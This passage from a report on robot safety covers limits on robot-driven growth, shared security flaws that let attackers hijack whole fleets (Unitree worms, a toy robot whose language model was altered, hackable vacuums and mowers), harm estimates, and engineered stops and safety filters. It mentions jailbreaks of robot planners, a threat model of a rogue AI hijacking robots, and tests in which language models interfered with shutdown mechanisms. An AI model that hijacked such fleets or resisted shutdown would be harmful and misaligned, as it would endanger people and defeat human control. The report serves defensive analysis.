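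Davidson and Hadshar expect a large increase in production before that point. AI could watch manual workers through cameras and advise them as they work, which might double their output. Better management could then triple it, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise production about tenfold, but only once. The factories would still be full of people during this stage, and any of them could refuse to work on a dangerous project.

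### Possible growth and likely growth

People may not choose the highest growth rate an economy can reach. Binder's fastest figures leave nothing for food, homes or hospitals beyond what production needs. He gives a doubling time of 26 months for a society that consumes more, and a society that cared less about growth would take longer. Buyers also have to want the robots. The federation lists high training and maintenance costs, unsettled safety standards and the lack of a strong business case among the reasons companies have not adopted more humanoids.

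Competition could push the growth rate back up. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour's army might not accept falling that far behind. Davidson and Hadshar also expect rival states to compete for the military technology that such growth would make possible. These are good reasons to think some countries would try to grow quickly, but they don't show that a country could persuade its people to give up most of what they consume, or that its neighbours would do nothing while it pulled ahead.

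### Chips, magnets and permits

An input-output table measures industries in dollars, so it can hide a shortage of one cheap part. It may show that a country produces plenty of electronics when the country has none of a chip that a robot needs. A factory cannot finish a robot if even one component is missing. Optimus has about 10,000 components, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists the limited supply of rare-earth magnets from China among Tesla's unsolved problems.

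Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never permanently stopped economic growth, because people found more of the material, used less of it or replaced it. Binder makes a similar case for metals. Copper mining might need two or three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, but this would barely slow the whole economy. Both replies are convincing over decades but less so over the first few years, before new magnet plants and chip factories have opened. A one-year doubling time requires every supplier, including the slowest, to double its output each year.

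Construction time matters for the same reason. In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about 11 months if buildings become useful immediately, and in about 17 months if they take two years. He points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The scenarios behind his later estimate also assume that advanced AI reduces the time for permits to zero. AI can fill in the forms quickly, but it cannot make a town council meet sooner, and residents who oppose a nearby smelter may go to court.

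### Growth that everyone can see

A network of factories that doubles every year would be very hard to hide. It would need mines, power lines and a construction industry with four times its usual share of the economy, all of which show up in satellite pictures and trade figures. Timothy B. Lee's argument that officials would notice a secret weapons factory applies even more strongly to thousands of new plants. Governments would also have time to act, since a robot population that doubles every year takes ten years to grow from 100,000 to over 100 million.

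Governments might see the growth and still allow it. The factories would be making cheap goods that many voters depend on, and each government might fear falling behind if it stopped first. Exponential growth also makes it easy to wait too long. If the number of robots doubles every year, a government that waits one more year faces twice as many.

### A test with three generations

An experiment could settle the question. A network of robots and machines would build a second network, which would then build a third, all without human workers. The third is needed because the first network could give the second a stock of bought chips and bearings that the second could not replace. Observers would record everything the networks bought from outside and how long each generation took. If purchases fell almost to zero and the third network was ready about a year after the second, the estimates by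 Davidson and Hadshar and by Binder would be roughly right. If AI became as skilful as the best factory workers but the networks still had to buy a tenth of their parts many years later, the estimates would be far too fast.

Nobody is close to running this test, but robot makers could give an early indication by publishing the hours of human work that go into each robot, including work at suppliers, and the share of new factory equipment that robots build without human help. Sales figures are a poor substitute because shipments of humanoids are already doubling every six months with people doing the work.

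## How many robots one flaw can reach, and how much harm follows

Robots of the same make usually run the same software and depend on the same servers, so those already in use can fail together, however slowly their numbers grow. N, the number of units in the formula N × f × h × T, can therefore be very large for a single flaw. The harm also depends on what the robots can do and how quickly their maker reacts.

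### What robots of one make have in common

One flaw can affect several robot models. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, notes that all Unitree models use firmware (a machine's built-in software) derived from the same original code. The flaw therefore affected two humanoid models and two robot dog models, despite their very different bodies.

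Robots can also share a cryptographic key, a secret used to protect a machine's messages and verify that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that the security company Alias Robotics found the same key in every Unitree G1 and in other Unitree models. Someone who copies the key from one of these robots can therefore use it on the others.

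Most makers can also send new software to all their robots at once, and so could anyone who gained control of the update channel. Some robots depend even more on their maker's servers, because the program that decides what they do runs there. The security researcher Sammy Azdoufal says of one toy that "the brain isn't in the robot" (Cybernews, *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*).

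Many robots seem to be poorly protected. In December 2026 a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON opened a database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), 167 of the database's 255 robot entries describe flaws that someone could exploit over a network without logging in. Only half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90 percent of the entries for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect people's physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of real attacks.

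### "A software update away"

Vermeer and colleagues argue in a RAND paper that this sharing threatens national security. Robots already far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff, so the officials responsible for public safety could watch only a few of them. Each robot is also inside the place it might attack, like a disloyal employee. If a hostile state or a rogue AI found a flaw common to many robots, it could send them all malicious instructions, and a capable controller would then work out the details on the spot. They therefore warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying an adversary.

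They expect some attackers to do more harm than others. An individual might use hijacked robots to stalk or assault someone with less risk of being injured or arrested, and at worst might cause one event with many casualties. They also imagine AI agents that could be hired to hijack robots. Organised groups could cause several mass-casualty events, and only a state, or something with similar resources, could wage what amounts to a war inside another country. They worry particularly about China, whose companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, because dependence on one country's robots would make it easier for that country to sabotage them or spy through them.

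However, an update can change only a robot's controller. A better controller would not give a robot vacuum cleaner hands, and most robots now in use are machines of this kind. Vermeer and colleagues accept this, and think the greatest danger would come from future robots that combine very capable AI with the ability to move freely, handle objects skilfully and run the AI on board.

The claim that one flaw could reach millions of robots needs more support. The robots now in use come from many companies, each with its own servers and keys, so one malicious update would normally reach only one company's products. An attacker could reach more by breaking into several companies, and AI may make that easier. IOActive (2026) describes 38 flaws that an AI tool helped find in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The lawnmowers all used the same login details, but only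 a few hundred were connected. Whether one flaw can reach millions depends on how large the biggest fleets become, and the break-ins that researchers have demonstrated since 2025 give an idea of their size so far.

### Within radio range

Attacks over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, reach the fewest robots. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, a report on flaws in the Unitree G1 robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of any G1. The intruder could have watched and listened through the robot, walked it out of the building or switched off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), and Laflamme points out that it could seriously hurt a child if it ran into one. The reports mention no injuries.

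A hijacked G1 could also attack the next G1 within range, so the attack could spread as a worm. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would have spread.

A worm of this kind keeps growing only if each hijacked robot reaches, on average, more than one that is not yet hijacked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warehouse has 40 G1s, all within range of one another, and each takeover takes ten minutes. The number of hijacked robots would double every ten minutes, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on, until all 40 were hijacked after an hour. The worm could then spread no further unless somebody took a hijacked robot to a place with other G1s. The same would be true of a worm on a single G1 in a university lobby.

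Unitree's response shows how quickly a central fix can work. The attack on other people's robots depended on one of the company's online services, which Unitree corrected in July, before Laflamme published. This protected every G1 from strangers at once, and owners did not have to do anything. Faults in the robot itself took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not find a confirmed firmware fix (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that firmware Unitree released on 1 September blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

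Other researchers had already described such a worm in September 2025. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that their exploit, UniPwn, affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. Unitree sold about 39,000 humanoids and four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, so N was probably in the tens of thousands at most. An attacker would also have had to get close to each group of robots. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that the spread would depend on how owners set up and patch their robots. PC Gamer reports that the researchers complained of "no meaningful engagement" from Unitree. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes.

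At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, Chinese researchers showed one robot infecting another. OODA Loop reports that the second robot was offline, so disconnecting it from the internet would not have protected it. heise online's *39C3* describes a demonstration in which a humanoid hijacked by researchers from the security company DARKNAVY punched a test dummy hard when it heard a codeword. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the announcement of his talk, DARKNAVY's Qu warns of weaknesses in the robots' radio links, online services and on-board AI. DARKNAVY criticized makers such as Unitree for protecting their own trade secrets better than their customers, and noted that Unitree had only just set up a security team.

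The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, shares this problem with humanoids. INCIBE also lists flaws in it that would let an intruder on the robot's own Wi-Fi network steer it and keep the operator from taking back control. The agency knew of no fix for them.

### Through the maker's servers

Attacks through a maker's online service have no such limit on distance. In October 2026 Azdoufal showed that he could get into the service behind Eiliko, a talking toy robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could see data including 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children. In a test that a reporter had agreed to, he also changed the memory of the reporter's robot and the way its language model answered. The toy then told the reporter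 that his parents had died in a car accident.

Azdoufal says an attacker could make such changes to all 68,000 robots at once, but he rightly demonstrated them on only a few. The counts are also uncertain. Cybernews reports 8.3 million conversations, and 103,956 household internet addresses for Eiliko alone. A household's address can change over time, so the address count may include some households more than once.

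Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that an Eiliko weighs about 230 grams. If it fell off a table 75 centimetres high, it would land with less than two joules of energy. The harm comes from what it hears and what it tells people, including lonely people and children who trust it. *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026) reports that Energize Lab had not replied to reporters after more than a month of attempts. Cybernews also mentions signs that criminals had already broken into one of the company's servers.

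Azdoufal had found an earlier case by accident in February, when he tried to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, switch on their microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. An AI coding assistant, which PC Gamer identifies as Claude Code, helped him study how the vacuum communicated with DJI, so he needed less expertise than such work once required. Azdoufal reported the problem, and DJI fixed the main flaw within days, though others took longer.

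The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) gives the largest estimate of how many robots one flaw could reach. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that an attacker could use login details from one Shark vacuum to drive others in the same region of the online service, watch through their cameras and read their maps of the home. In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 vacuums in one region, and 673,816 of them replied as he would expect a vulnerable machine to. He broke into only vacuums he had bought, so 673,816 is an estimate of how many he could have reached. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* notes that an attacker would first have needed a suitable vacuum. That would deter casual hackers, but a determined one would only have to buy one.

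SharkNinja, the maker, received the details on 11 March. Tokay0 lost patience and published on 13 July. By his account, the company fixed the flaw on 20 July, 131 days after receiving the details but only seven days after publication. The company made the repair on its own servers, so owners did not have to do anything. There is no public evidence that criminals ever used the flaw.

A robot vacuum cleaner can be used to spy on people, but not easily to hurt them. The Yarbo robot lawnmower is more dangerous because it weighs about 200 pounds (91 kilograms) and has blades. Andreas Makris, a researcher in Germany, drove one at a journalist in the United States. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?* says he plotted more than 11,000 Yarbo machines on a live map, while Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* says roughly 6,000 were affected. Every machine had the same administrator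 password. Owners could change it, but the next software update would change it back, according to Sims in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*.

Makris could make a mower ready to run again after someone had pressed its emergency stop, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026). This weakens the usual argument for expecting a short T, which is that a bystander can press the emergency stop. Nobody reported an injury. Yarbo confirmed the main findings, reset the passwords and began to give each machine a unique password. It also kept a way for its engineers to connect to the mowers, which neither Makris nor the journalist thought wise.

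In September, researchers found 14 flaws in the online services of Mammotion, another maker of robot lawnmowers. Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reports that the researchers could have obtained data from about 337,000 accounts, and that some of the flaws let an outsider control a mower. The number of mowers an attacker could have controlled may be much lower than the number of accounts.

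When an attacker uses a robot to spy, the months before a repair count toward T, because a hidden camera does harm until someone finds it. T is much shorter for a mower that chases people, because its victims will notice, and the slow repair mainly gives an attacker more time to prepare. Slow repairs by makers are therefore worst when the harm is hard to notice, which is also the kind of harm small home robots are best suited to cause.

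### Cars that fail together

The same problem had appeared in cars a decade earlier. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway. They cut power to the wheels and later, in a car park, disabled the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. The journalist was unhurt. The researchers had estimated that up to 471,000 cars were vulnerable.

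Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The mobile phone company whose network carried the attack blocked it centrally, which protected owners within days. The permanent fix was a software update that Fiat Chrysler mailed to owners on USB sticks. Each owner had to install it or take the car to a dealer. The Jeep was an ordinary car with a driver, but the case showed that one flaw could reach hundreds of thousands of heavy vehicles through a phone network.

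No attacker is known to have taken over a fleet of driverless taxis, but ordinary faults have stopped fleets. In June 2022, nearly 60 cars of the American company Cruise lost contact with a company server over about 90 minutes and stopped where they were in San Francisco. Some blocked crossings, and staff had to move them.

A power cut in the same city caused a different kind of failure on 20 December 2025. It put out the traffic lights in many districts, and taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The cars crossed more than 7,000 other dark junctions that day without this problem. Waymo suspended the service until the next day, then changed the software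 so that cars would take widespread power cuts into account. No injuries were reported.

Waymo's weak point was the small number of people who responded to its cars' requests for help. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably not have revealed the problem, because the staff could respond to a single car immediately. Some shared flaws appear only when much of a fleet needs help at the same time, which is most likely in an emergency.

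Fleets can also share a fault in how they drive. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company fixed the fault with an update, so nobody had to bring in a car. Repairs on this scale depend on the same update channel that an attacker could abuse.

Robotaxi accidents have badly hurt people, but usually involve only one robotaxi at a time. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars because any of them might have done the same. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise took its whole fleet off the road. Because the first injury was severe and visible, the fleet was stopped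 before the flaw could affect many cars at once.

### What a bad update did to 8.5 million computers

The best comparison from software is an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers on 19 July 2024. The update was meant to help Windows computers recognise new attacks, but a mistake in it made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than one percent of all Windows machines.

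The users included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Parametrix, which insures against such failures, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Repairing the computers took far longer than breaking them. Many did not stay running long enough to receive a correction over the internet, so staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the faulty file by hand. Ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of the affected systems were working again.

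The same mistake in a robot fleet would add some problems. A humanoid may fall over when its controller crashes, a driverless car may stop in a tunnel, and repair staff would have to find the robots. But no robot fleet is close to 8.5 million machines that so many essential services depend on. The CrowdStrike crash was an accident, and an attacker with the same access could have deleted data instead of just crashing the computers.

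### Four rough estimates

The estimates below give h in dollars, counting a death as $10 million and a serious injury as $1 million. Both values are assumptions, though US transport officials use roughly similar amounts to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. A dagger (†) marks every other assumed value in the table. The 68,000 home robots are the Eiliko fleet, and the 8.5 million computers are those that crashed in 2024.

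| Case | N | f | h, per unit per hour | T | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One humanoid, low | 1 | 1 | $2,000† | 6 minutes† | $200 |
| One humanoid, high | 1 | 1 | $10 million† | 1 hour† | $10 million |
| Small home robots, low | 68,000 | 0.01† | $0.10† | 2 hours† | about $140 |
| Small home robots, high | 68,000 | 0.5† | $1† | 30 days† | about $24 million |
| Robotaxis in one city, low | 1,000† | 0.1† | $50† | 2 hours† | $10,000 |
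| Robotaxis in one city, high | 1,000† | 0.5† | $10 million† | 15 minutes† | $1.25 billion |
| Faulty software update, low | 8.5 million | 1 | $10† | 8 hours† | $680 million |
| Faulty software update, high | 8.5 million | 1 | $50† | 24 hours† | $10.2 billion |

In the low case, the humanoid knocks over some furniture before its owner switches it off, while in the high case it kills someone within an hour. The assumed values of h differ by a factor of 5,000 and those of T only by ten, so h matters most. Six minutes may also be an optimistic estimate of how long it takes to switch the robot off. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid fell on its back and thrashed after its remote control reportedly failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* describes several engineers who knew the machine struggling to restrain it and switch it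 off.

For the small home robots, the high estimate is 68,000 × 0.5 × $1 × 720 hours = $24.48 million. A dollar an hour for a month is an average of $720 per affected household, covering distress, lost privacy and occasional fraud, though most households would lose nothing and some would lose much more. The duration, T, differs most between the low and high cases, by a factor of 360. An attacker who makes every robot shout insults will be discovered within hours, while one who only listens could continue for a month or longer.

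In the low case, the robotaxis stand still for two hours and annoy people. In the high case, somebody takes control of 500 of them and drives them at pedestrians. The calculation assumes that each car kills one person per hour on average, and that the company or the police stop them all after 15 minutes, so 125 people die. Nobody has shown that such an attack is possible, and a constant h is unrealistic because a car that has hit a wall can't go on to hit anyone else. But h differs by a factor of 200,000 between the two cases, far more than any other value in the table. The harm from a fault in a robotaxi fleet therefore depends mostly on whether it makes the cars stop or drive dangerously.

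The software update does the most harm in the table because N is so large, even though the loss per computer is only $10 to $50 an hour. The value of f is 1 because Microsoft's estimate includes only computers that crashed. Parametrix's estimate of the losses falls between the low and high results, which suggests that the assumed values are not absurd. This is a weak check, because Parametrix's estimate covers only some of the companies and the assumed values are guesses.

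None of these robots combines a large N with a large h. The toys are numerous but can do little physical harm, and the humanoids and robotaxis are dangerous but fewer. Suppose instead that 68,000 humanoids worked in people's homes under one flawed controller, that half were switched on, and that each of those seriously injured someone once every 100 hours on average. Then h would be $10,000, and the harm in the first hour would be 68,000 × 0.5 × $10,000 × 1 = $340 million, or 340 serious injuries. The injury rate is invented, but the number of robots is less far-fetched. Some forecasters expect more than a million humanoids to be shipped in 2030, and a company with a tenth of that market would pass 68,000 within a year.

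Software with the same reach could do at least as much harm. The low estimate for the faulty update is twice the result for this imaginary humanoid fleet. The harm differs in kind, because most of the companies that lost money in 2024 recovered, while many serious injuries never heal completely.

### What the estimates leave out

Multiplying an average h by the number of robots hides the few machines that are in dangerous places. Sims reports that Makris found 12 Yarbo machines within three kilometres of a major nuclear power plant. A lawnmower can't affect a reactor from that distance. But if one of 11,000 hijacked robots worked beside a fuel tank and could open a valve, it could do more harm than the other 10,999 together. Accounting for such cases would require listing the robots by location and adding up their harm one by one, and most makers do not publish such a list.

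The estimates also leave out panic. If several robotaxis drove into crowds, people might run into traffic or crush one another at exits, even in cities where every taxi was working normally. Owners of other makes of robot could not quickly find out whether theirs were safe. An attacker could cause panic with very little control over the robots, for example by making thousands of toys announce a nonexistent attack in the same minute.

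Finally, people lose the service the robots provided. After the failures in San Francisco, passengers needed another way home, and the stopped cars could have delayed an ambulance. People lose more when they depend more on the robots, and the loss can continue after the danger has passed, since a company may keep its fleet switched off until it understands the fault. Cruise never restored its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it in December 2024.

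Whoever decides whether to stop a fleet therefore has to weigh the harm of stopping it against the harm of letting it run. An operator can easily switch off 68,000 talking toys on mere suspicion. If the robots carried medicines around hospitals or helped disabled people out of bed, stopping them all could injure patients within hours, whether or not the alarm was real. An attacker might be able to cause that harm just by persuading the operator to turn the robots off.

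## Limits and stops built into the machine

The makers of a robot can limit how fast and how hard its motors move, even though they may not be able to predict everything its controller will do. They can also add a stop that works after the controller has crashed or a hacker has taken it over. In the formula N × f × h × T, the limits lower the hourly harm h, and the stop shortens the time T. Factories have relied on both for decades. These measures work best on an arm that is bolted to the floor and less well on a machine that flies or balances on two legs, because stopping such a machine can itself hurt someone.

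### Slower, weaker and less flexible

Speed is the simplest thing to limit. Slowing the 35-kilogram humanoid from two metres a second to one cuts the energy of a collision by three-quarters, from 70 joules to 17.5. Once a robot is pressing someone against a wall, force matters more than speed, and that force depends on the torque, or twisting strength, of its joints. A shoulder motor with a torque of 70 newton-metres pushes with 70 newtons at the end of a one-metre arm, but with 700 newtons ten centimetres from the joint. A torque limit that keeps the force at the hand low can therefore still allow a dangerous force near the shoulder, so makers may also restrict a joint's range of motion to keep it from closing on a finger.

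Engineers base force limits on what the human body can bear. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, traces this approach to robots that work beside people. The technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, lists limits on force, pressure and energy. The force limit for a slow squeeze is 140 newtons on the hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons on the face.

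Such limits can make a robot much less useful. Motors that could never push harder than 140 newtons could not lift more than 14 kilograms. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid announced in September 2026, can repeatedly lift 22.7 kilograms. That takes at least 223 newtons. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of robots that care for old people, so that they don't pinch anyone while lifting. But lifting a 70-kilogram adult takes almost 690 newtons, so the arms still have to be strong. A robot could be allowed a large force for lifting but only a small one in unexpected contact, but then its sensors and software have to distinguish the two situations.

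Some jobs need little force. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* quotes Brad Porter, the head of Cobot, whose wheeled robots push hospital carts at walking speed. The robots do not have a crushing grip because the work does not require one.

Borrowing a general rule from cybersecurity, Vermeer and colleagues propose that a robot should have only the hardware and software its task requires, and that designers should have to justify anything more. This conflicts with the main selling point of humanoids, that one machine can do many jobs. They acknowledge the conflict, which arises because every ability that makes a robot more useful to its owner also makes it more useful to an attacker.

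Force limits also do nothing to stop a weak robot from opening a fuel valve.

### Three kinds of stop

Machine builders distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine but leaves the power on so it can hold its position. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could start again.

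Cutting the power works well for stopping a fixed arm. Springs close the brakes in its joints unless an electric current holds them open, so the arm locks whenever the current stops, even because of a broken cable. If the emergency button breaks the circuit directly, no command from the controller can override it. The Yarbo lawnmower lacked this protection, so a hacker could undo its emergency stop over the internet. In some tests, language models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the stop out of any software the model can change.

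A stop button also works only if somebody presses it, and a worker pinned by a robot may be unable to reach it. A remote control helps, but it depends on a radio link and can fail, as one reportedly did with the thrashing humanoid in Beijing.

### A second computer for safety

A separate safety controller can trigger a stop without waiting for a person. Engineers call this a safety function and rate its reliability. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that an earlier version of the Digit robot has a safety controller rated at performance level d. At this level, a dangerous failure happens on average between once in a million and once in ten million hours of operation.

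That is a good rating for one robot, but a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. If 68,000 humanoids worked 20 hours a day, they would run for a total of 1.36 million hours a day. At the weak end of the range, the fleet's safety functions would have more than one dangerous failure a day. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because the robot would also have to do something dangerous before anyone found the fault. The rating covers only faults, not how often a hacker would succeed.

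The location of the safety controller also matters. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if communication with it failed, the robot fell over. Agility later put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, so that it could come to a controlled halt if the link failed. The company still did not consider Digit safe enough to work among people, and kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

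Agility wants Digit 5 to work without them. When its sensors detect a person, a separate safety controller can make the robot steer around the person, stop or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes around a corner. Agility plans to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027, so there is no independent evidence yet of how well this works in a busy warehouse.

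Digit 5's safety system has to recognise a person before it can protect them, unlike an emergency button. It does this with AI running on an Nvidia computer inside the robot. If the AI fails to detect a worker crouching behind a pallet, the safety controller will not react, however reliable its circuits are. Agility accepts that it has to measure how often the AI fails and keep checking robots in use, because their surroundings may differ from those the company planned for.

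Amit Goel of Nvidia told Mint that a robot's safety computer and the computer that does the work need to communicate often. This lets the robot keep working when a person is nearby but not in danger. It also makes the two computers less independent, since a fault or an attack could pass from one to the other.

### How much room a stop needs

Even a perfect stop comes too late if the person is already within reach. Safety engineers calculate the minimum distance with the formula

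S = K × T + C.

S is how far from the danger a sensor must detect a person, and K is the person's approach speed. T here is the number of seconds between detection and the machine stopping. C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts.

A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in the half second a machine takes to stop. Adding an allowance of 0.85 metres, roughly an arm's length, brings the total distance to 1.65 metres. If worn brakes double the stopping time, the total rises to 2.45 metres.

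This calculation assumes the machine stays in one place, but a walking robot keeps moving while it stops. If a humanoid approaches the person at two metres a second, takes a tenth of a second to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, it travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.4 metres while braking. The required distance therefore grows from 1.65 to 2.25 metres.

The humanoid that ran the Beijing half-marathon averaged about seven metres a second. With the same reaction time and braking strength, it would travel 5.6 metres in the 1.5 seconds it took to stop. The person would walk 2.4 metres in that time, so the required distance, including the allowance for reach, would be 8.85 metres, which is longer than any room in most homes.

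A fixed arm can move fast without needing so much space. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence, had been certified to the main safety standard for industrial robots. The arm moves at up to ten metres a second and changes its speed when its sensors detect something nearby. It reaches only 90 centimetres, so it cannot hit anyone who stays farther away, though an object it throws might. At full speed, its maximum load of five kilograms would have 250 joules of energy. An outside testing company issued the certificate, which is better evidence than a promotional video but does not replace years of accident records.

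Large safety distances reduce a robot's working time. If people come too close 40 times an hour and each interruption lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses 20 minutes of every hour. Its owner then has a reason to shorten the distance or switch off the sensor. This is one argument for Digit 5's graded responses. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Agility wants to move away from robots that shut down abruptly and then need a restart.

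### Checking each command

A runtime safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and checks every command before the robot carries it out. It passes safe commands on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. Many filters use a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that slows the robot as it nears a limit. In its simplest form, the rule is

speed of approach ≤ a × d,

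where d is the remaining distance to the limit, such as a person's body, and a is a number that the engineer chooses. If a is 2 per second, the robot may approach at two metres a second from a metre away, at one metre a second from half a metre, and at 0.2 metres a second from ten centimetres. At the limit itself, the permitted speed is zero. A robot that started a metre away and always moved as fast as the rule allowed would be 13.5 centimetres away after one second and less than two centimetres away after two, but it would never quite arrive.

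If the controller commands 1.5 metres a second when the robot is half a metre away, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre a second. The filter works the same way whatever caused the bad command, so it can protect people from a programming error, a jailbreak or a hidden backdoor.

The rule works only if the robot can brake hard enough. In this example it initially has to slow down at four metres a second squared, which may be impossible on a wet floor. The rule can also fail when someone approaches the robot. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second from half a metre away closes the gap faster than the rule allows, so the robot would have to back away at 0.6 metres a second, which it can't do with a wall behind it.

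The filter also depends on accurate measurements. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres, the filter still lets the robot move at 0.4 metres a second when it touches the person. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker can cause such errors by feeding false signals to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

A more basic problem is that somebody has to define each danger for the filter in advance. A robot that slowly hands a knife to a toddler may obey every limit on speed and distance. Filters that check language can miss dangerous movements because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to one. They want robots to have both kinds of check, as well as hardware safeguards.

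In 2025, some of the researchers who had jailbroken the robot dog tested RoboGuard, a filter that checks a robot's plans before the robot acts on them. A language model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings, and a second program changes any plan that would break them. Under attack, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92 percent to less than 2.5 percent, without making the robots worse at harmless tasks.

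An attacker could still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had a 2.5 percent chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 40 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A robot would therefore also need to lock out or report someone who kept trying.

AEGIS, another filter, applies a barrier rule to the movements of a robot foundation model. In late 2025 its developers reported that it improved obstacle avoidance by 59 percent in simulation and task success by 17 percent. The second result suggests that a filter can sometimes make a robot more useful, presumably because collisions had been making tasks fail. But a real kitchen has dangers other than obstacles, and many of them are harder to measure.

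### When cutting the power is dangerous

Every robot needs a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without hurting anyone. A fixed arm reaches one when its brakes lock. A standing humanoid falls over if it loses power, and Michele Silva, who works for a safety engineering firm, told Mint that it could crush someone. The humanoid Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so in a fall like the one worked out earlier for the 35-kilogram humanoid, gravity would add about 760 joules of energy instead of 200.

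A drone can be more dangerous despite its low weight. A two-kilogram drone that loses power 50 metres above a street can gain up to 980 joules of kinetic energy as it falls, though air resistance will reduce this somewhat.

According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Digit's emergency stop does not cut power to the motors until the robot can stop without falling. This controlled stop requires working motors and balancing software, and a seized knee may make it impossible.

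Neura Robotics, a German company, has tried to prepare for such a failure. Its founder told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself so that it doesn't topple onto someone nearby. Dexmate, a California company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery. The robot should stay upright without power, but it can't climb stairs.

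Vermeer and colleagues suggest that a robot that can still move should give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to reaching a safe place to wait for repair, such as a corner of a room, the side of a road or a landing area. A drone that can't reach a safe place should crash where it will not kill anyone or destroy important infrastructure.

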